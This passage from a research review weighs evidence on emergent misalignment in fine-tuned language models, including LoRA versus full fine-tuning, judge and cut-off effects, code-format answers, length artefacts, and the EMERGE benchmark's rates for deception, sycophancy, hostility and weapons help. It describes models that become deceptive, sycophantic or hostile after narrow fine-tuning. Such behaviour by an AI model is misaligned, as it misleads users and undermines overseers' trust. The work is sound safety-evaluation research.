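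If the theory applies to emergent misalignment, the low-dimensional structure is in the original model, not in the update. A full-rank update can then cause the damage as long as part of it lies in the sensitive subspace. Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning consistently produces higher harmfulness scores. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, training on bad medical advice gave 2.46 with LoRA and 3.65 with full fine-tuning, while training on risky financial advice gave 4.71 with LoRA and 3.82 with full fine-tuning.

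## How reliable are the measurements of broad misalignment?

Much of the evidence that rank matters consists of differences of a few percentage points. On insecure code, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is about three points, and Cundy's peak is about two points high. The misalignment rates come from a judge model's scores on answers to eight questions. A different judge, cut-off or question format can change a rate by more than three points.

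### Judges and cut-offs

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, scored the same answers in several ways. When they used the judge's single most probable score for each answer, a model fine-tuned on legal data had a misalignment rate of 26.9% or 42.0%, depending on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. When they averaged over all the scores the judge might have given, as in the original work, the rate was 32.7% under both rules, because the average rarely falls on exactly 30. Averaging doesn't remove differences between judges, though. With single scores and the same cut-off, GPT-4o mini gave a rate of 3.7% on another model's answers, and GPT-5 mini gave 8.0%.

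Comparisons within one study are safer than the rates themselves. Suppose a judge misses a share m of the misaligned answers and wrongly flags a share f of the aligned ones. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is

f + (1 − m − f)p

The measured difference between two models is then (1 − m − f)(p₁ − p₂). If the error rates are the same for both models and m + f is below 1, the judge's errors shrink the difference but can't reverse it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports this pattern in 75 runs of a method that reduces misalignment. Raising the cut-off from 20 to 40 changed the average reduction from 1.6 to 6.7 points, but at every cut-off at least 96% of the runs showed a reduction.

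Drake and Eberstadt judged all their comparisons with one local Qwen model, which agreed with GPT-4o about misalignment on 97.8% of 678 test answers. When it scored one set of 800 answers a second time, it labelled 41 as misaligned instead of 38. Random judging error of about 0.4 percentage points is too small to explain a three-point gap. A more serious problem is that the judge may make different errors on answers from LoRA and full fine-tuning, because the two methods produce different kinds of answers.

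### Answers written in code

The original judge prompt allows the judge to reply "CODE" instead of giving a score when a model answers an unrelated question with Python. Researchers count these answers differently when they calculate the misalignment rate. Askin and colleagues leave them out of the denominator, along with refusals and judgements they can't parse. Drake and Eberstadt keep them in the denominator but never count them as misaligned. If a model writes 700 of 800 answers in code and 5 of the 100 prose answers are misaligned, its rate is 5% under the first rule and 0.6% under the second.

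A model that has learned the coding task thoroughly may answer almost everything in code, which the second rule makes look aligned. This could create a false link between high rank and low misalignment, so Drake and Eberstadt also report the misalignment rate among coherent prose answers. From rank 1 to rank 64, that rate still falls about fivefold, compared with about eightfold among all answers.

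However, the prose answers may not be typical, because a model might write prose mainly on the questions that fine-tuning affected least. Asking the model to reason first is a better correction. Drake and Eberstadt did this with a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and 4 of its 243 coherent prose answers over two prompt formats were misaligned. The 95% interval is roughly 0.6 to 4.2%, which just includes the 4.0% misalignment rate among all answers from the same model when it was fine-tuned with LoRA and did not reason first.

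### The format of the question

Another option is to let the model answer in code and judge the content of the code. Betley and colleagues asked models to answer the eight questions in JSON, a common data format, or as Python strings. Both formats raised the misalignment rate of GPT-4o trained on insecure code. The Python format raised it in every insecure-code model, including some that had seemed aligned on the ordinary questions.

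Models trained on the number-sequence data also showed the most misalignment when questions resembled the training examples, beginning with a few random numbers and asking for a comma-separated list of three to seven words. Control models trained on numbers from an ordinary or helpful GPT-4o had misalignment rates at or near zero in every format, so the format alone did not produce the misalignment.

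A misalignment rate near zero on the standard questions is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned only the narrow task. GPT-4o trained on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat looked aligned on those questions, but not when it had to answer in Python strings. The fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct might behave the same way, in which case full fine-tuning would have limited the misalignment to code-like prompts instead of preventing it. Asking LoRA and fully fine-tuned models to answer the questions in Python strings would test this.

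Code-like formats make it harder to decide what counts as broad misalignment. Hao and Andrews (2026), in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, count only a shift in the model's "personality" as emergent misalignment, not overfitting. Under that definition, a model that answers a question about marriage with an insecure database query has probably just overfitted. They accept that the boundary between the two isn't sharp.

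### Harmless data and imperfect controls

Some harmless training data also produces misaligned answers. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 examples of unpopular aesthetic preferences, and separately on 200 accurate answers that mentioned things like manure or medical stool samples. Of the coherent answers to the eight standard questions, 5.9% were misaligned after training on the aesthetic preferences and 4.5% after training on the accurate answers. These rates are as high as those from insecure code in several open models.

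This may be a real effect of unusual data, since Li and colleagues found that training on unpopular preferences shifts a model in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice. Either way, a rate of a few per cent doesn't show that a model has picked up harmful intent from its training data. A comparison with ordinary good answers can't show this either, because those answers aren't unusual.

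Betley and colleagues describe the secure-code control dataset as parallel to the insecure one, but Domingues and colleagues report that the two share less than 5% of their prompts. Part of any difference in behaviour between models trained on them could therefore come from the coding requests rather than from whether the code is secure.

### The length of the answers

*An Emergent Mirage* shows how an incidental feature of the data can produce a convincing result. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first round of risky advice quickly misaligned the model, and about 40 safe examples reversed the misalignment. The second round of risky advice had little effect, so the model seemed to have become resistant to it.

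But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second round. They attribute most of the apparent rapid recovery to the difference in length. The fast recovery that Wang and colleagues reported in GPT-4o needs the same check. The initial misalignment was not an artefact of this kind, since it appeared with both rank-one and rank-32 adapters. The researchers say their results don't mean emergent misalignment is absent.

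They also looked for an internal sign of when misalignment begins. Earlier work by Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition in a rank-one adapter. To detect one, the researchers compared the adapter's vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

cos(v₍t−5₎ − v₍t₎, v₍t+5₎ − v₍t₎)

This measure is −1 if the vector keeps moving in a straight line and +1 if it reverses. It spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but misalignment didn't rise at the same time, and later phases had many peaks and troughs. The size of the gradient didn't predict the onset of misalignment either.

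This counts against using a sudden turn as a warning sign, but it is weaker evidence about the low-rank explanation. An adapter that moved steadily towards a persona direction from the first step would never turn, so this measure would not detect the movement.

### Log-probabilities instead of judged answers

A judge can also miss a difference that another measure detects. In Nadaf's experiments, the judged answers did not show the expected contrast between insecure code and its educational version, although the log-probability margin separated the two at the first training step.

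The margin can register much smaller changes than the misalignment rate. One reason is that the judge used only about ten different scores, so with a cut-off of 30, the misalignment rate mostly reflects how often the judge gave one particular score. The margin can take any value, and it compares the same two answers before and after training.

The log-probability of misaligned answers can also change for reasons that have little to do with misalignment. When Betley and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct during training, the log-probabilities of misaligned choices changed rapidly at first whether the model was trained on secure or insecure code, and the two runs diverged only after about 40 steps. A large change in log-probability may also have no visible effect. If an answer has a log-probability of −150 and gains 40 nats, its probability is still e⁻¹¹⁰, and the model will practically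 never give it.

Nadaf's margin result therefore doesn't show that the apparent reason for the code changes how a model of this size behaves.

### A benchmark with eight behaviours

Domingues and colleagues designed a benchmark, EMERGE, to address several of these problems. It has 3,202 test items covering abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. It leaves out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, it compares the rate r before fine-tuning with the rate r′ afterwards:

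Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model shows the behaviour every time. The researchers fine-tuned eight open models on 13 harmful datasets, using rank-32 LoRA and one seed for each model-dataset pair. The table gives averages over the datasets, with the last three columns in percentage points.

| Model | Average Δ | Capability | Coherence | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
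| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

The controls are the best evidence that these shifts are real. Twelve of the 13 datasets have a control with the same prompts and good answers. Across all the controls, the average Δ was −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the harmful data. Loss of capability explains little of the difference, although it may have raised Ministral's score. Changing the coherence and misalignment thresholds also hardly affected the ranking of the models. Across 15 combinations, only models with similar scores changed places, and none moved by more than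 one rank.

The eight standard questions measure the overall size of the change fairly well, since their misalignment rate has a correlation of 0.84 with the average Δ, but they are much worse at showing which behaviours changed. In 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, the behaviour that differed most within each pair differed by a median of 0.28, while resampling the test items for a single model gave a difference of only 0.07.

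Deception accounts for most of the large disagreements and is hard to measure. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the two judges' agreement with human labels on deception was only 0.44 and 0.36. The formula for Δ also inflates changes that start from a high rate. For example, Gemma-4-31B's shift of 0.425 on deception is a rise of only about 12 percentage points from a starting rate of 70%.

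The eight behaviours mostly rise and fall together. After the researchers subtracted each dataset's average, a single pattern explained 77.5% of the remaining variation. A shared persona direction could produce this, but a simpler possible cause is that some models change more easily than others. Those models would score higher on every behaviour, whatever the internal mechanism, and the variation left after the subtraction is mainly between models.

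### Which findings survive

Bad medical advice produces effects too large for these problems to explain. After full fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's misalignment rate was about 22 times as high with bad medical advice as with good. Changing the judge only roughly doubled one of the rates that Gupta and colleagues measured. The code filter is also unlikely to explain the difference, because both datasets consist of prose. The finding that broad misalignment can occur without a limit on rank is therefore robust. The original insecure-code effect in GPT-4o is also robust.

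There is weaker evidence that LoRA spreads misalignment from insecure code further than full fine-tuning does. The difference appeared in four of five seeds in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, so it probably isn't sampling noise. But it falls from tenfold to twofold when only prose answers are counted, and it may change again with code-like questions. The evidence from transplanted persona directions is similarly weak, since they raised the misalignment rate by less than two percentage points more than random directions did.

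The shape of the rank curve is even less reliable. Cundy's peak near rank 50 depends mostly on two questions, and the decline from rank one that Drake and Eberstadt found comes from one training run per rank. EMERGE also gives reason to doubt that either curve applies to other models. Its insecure-code adapters, trained with the same rank, scaling and learning rate as Drake and Eberstadt's rank-32 adapters, had an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight standard questions.
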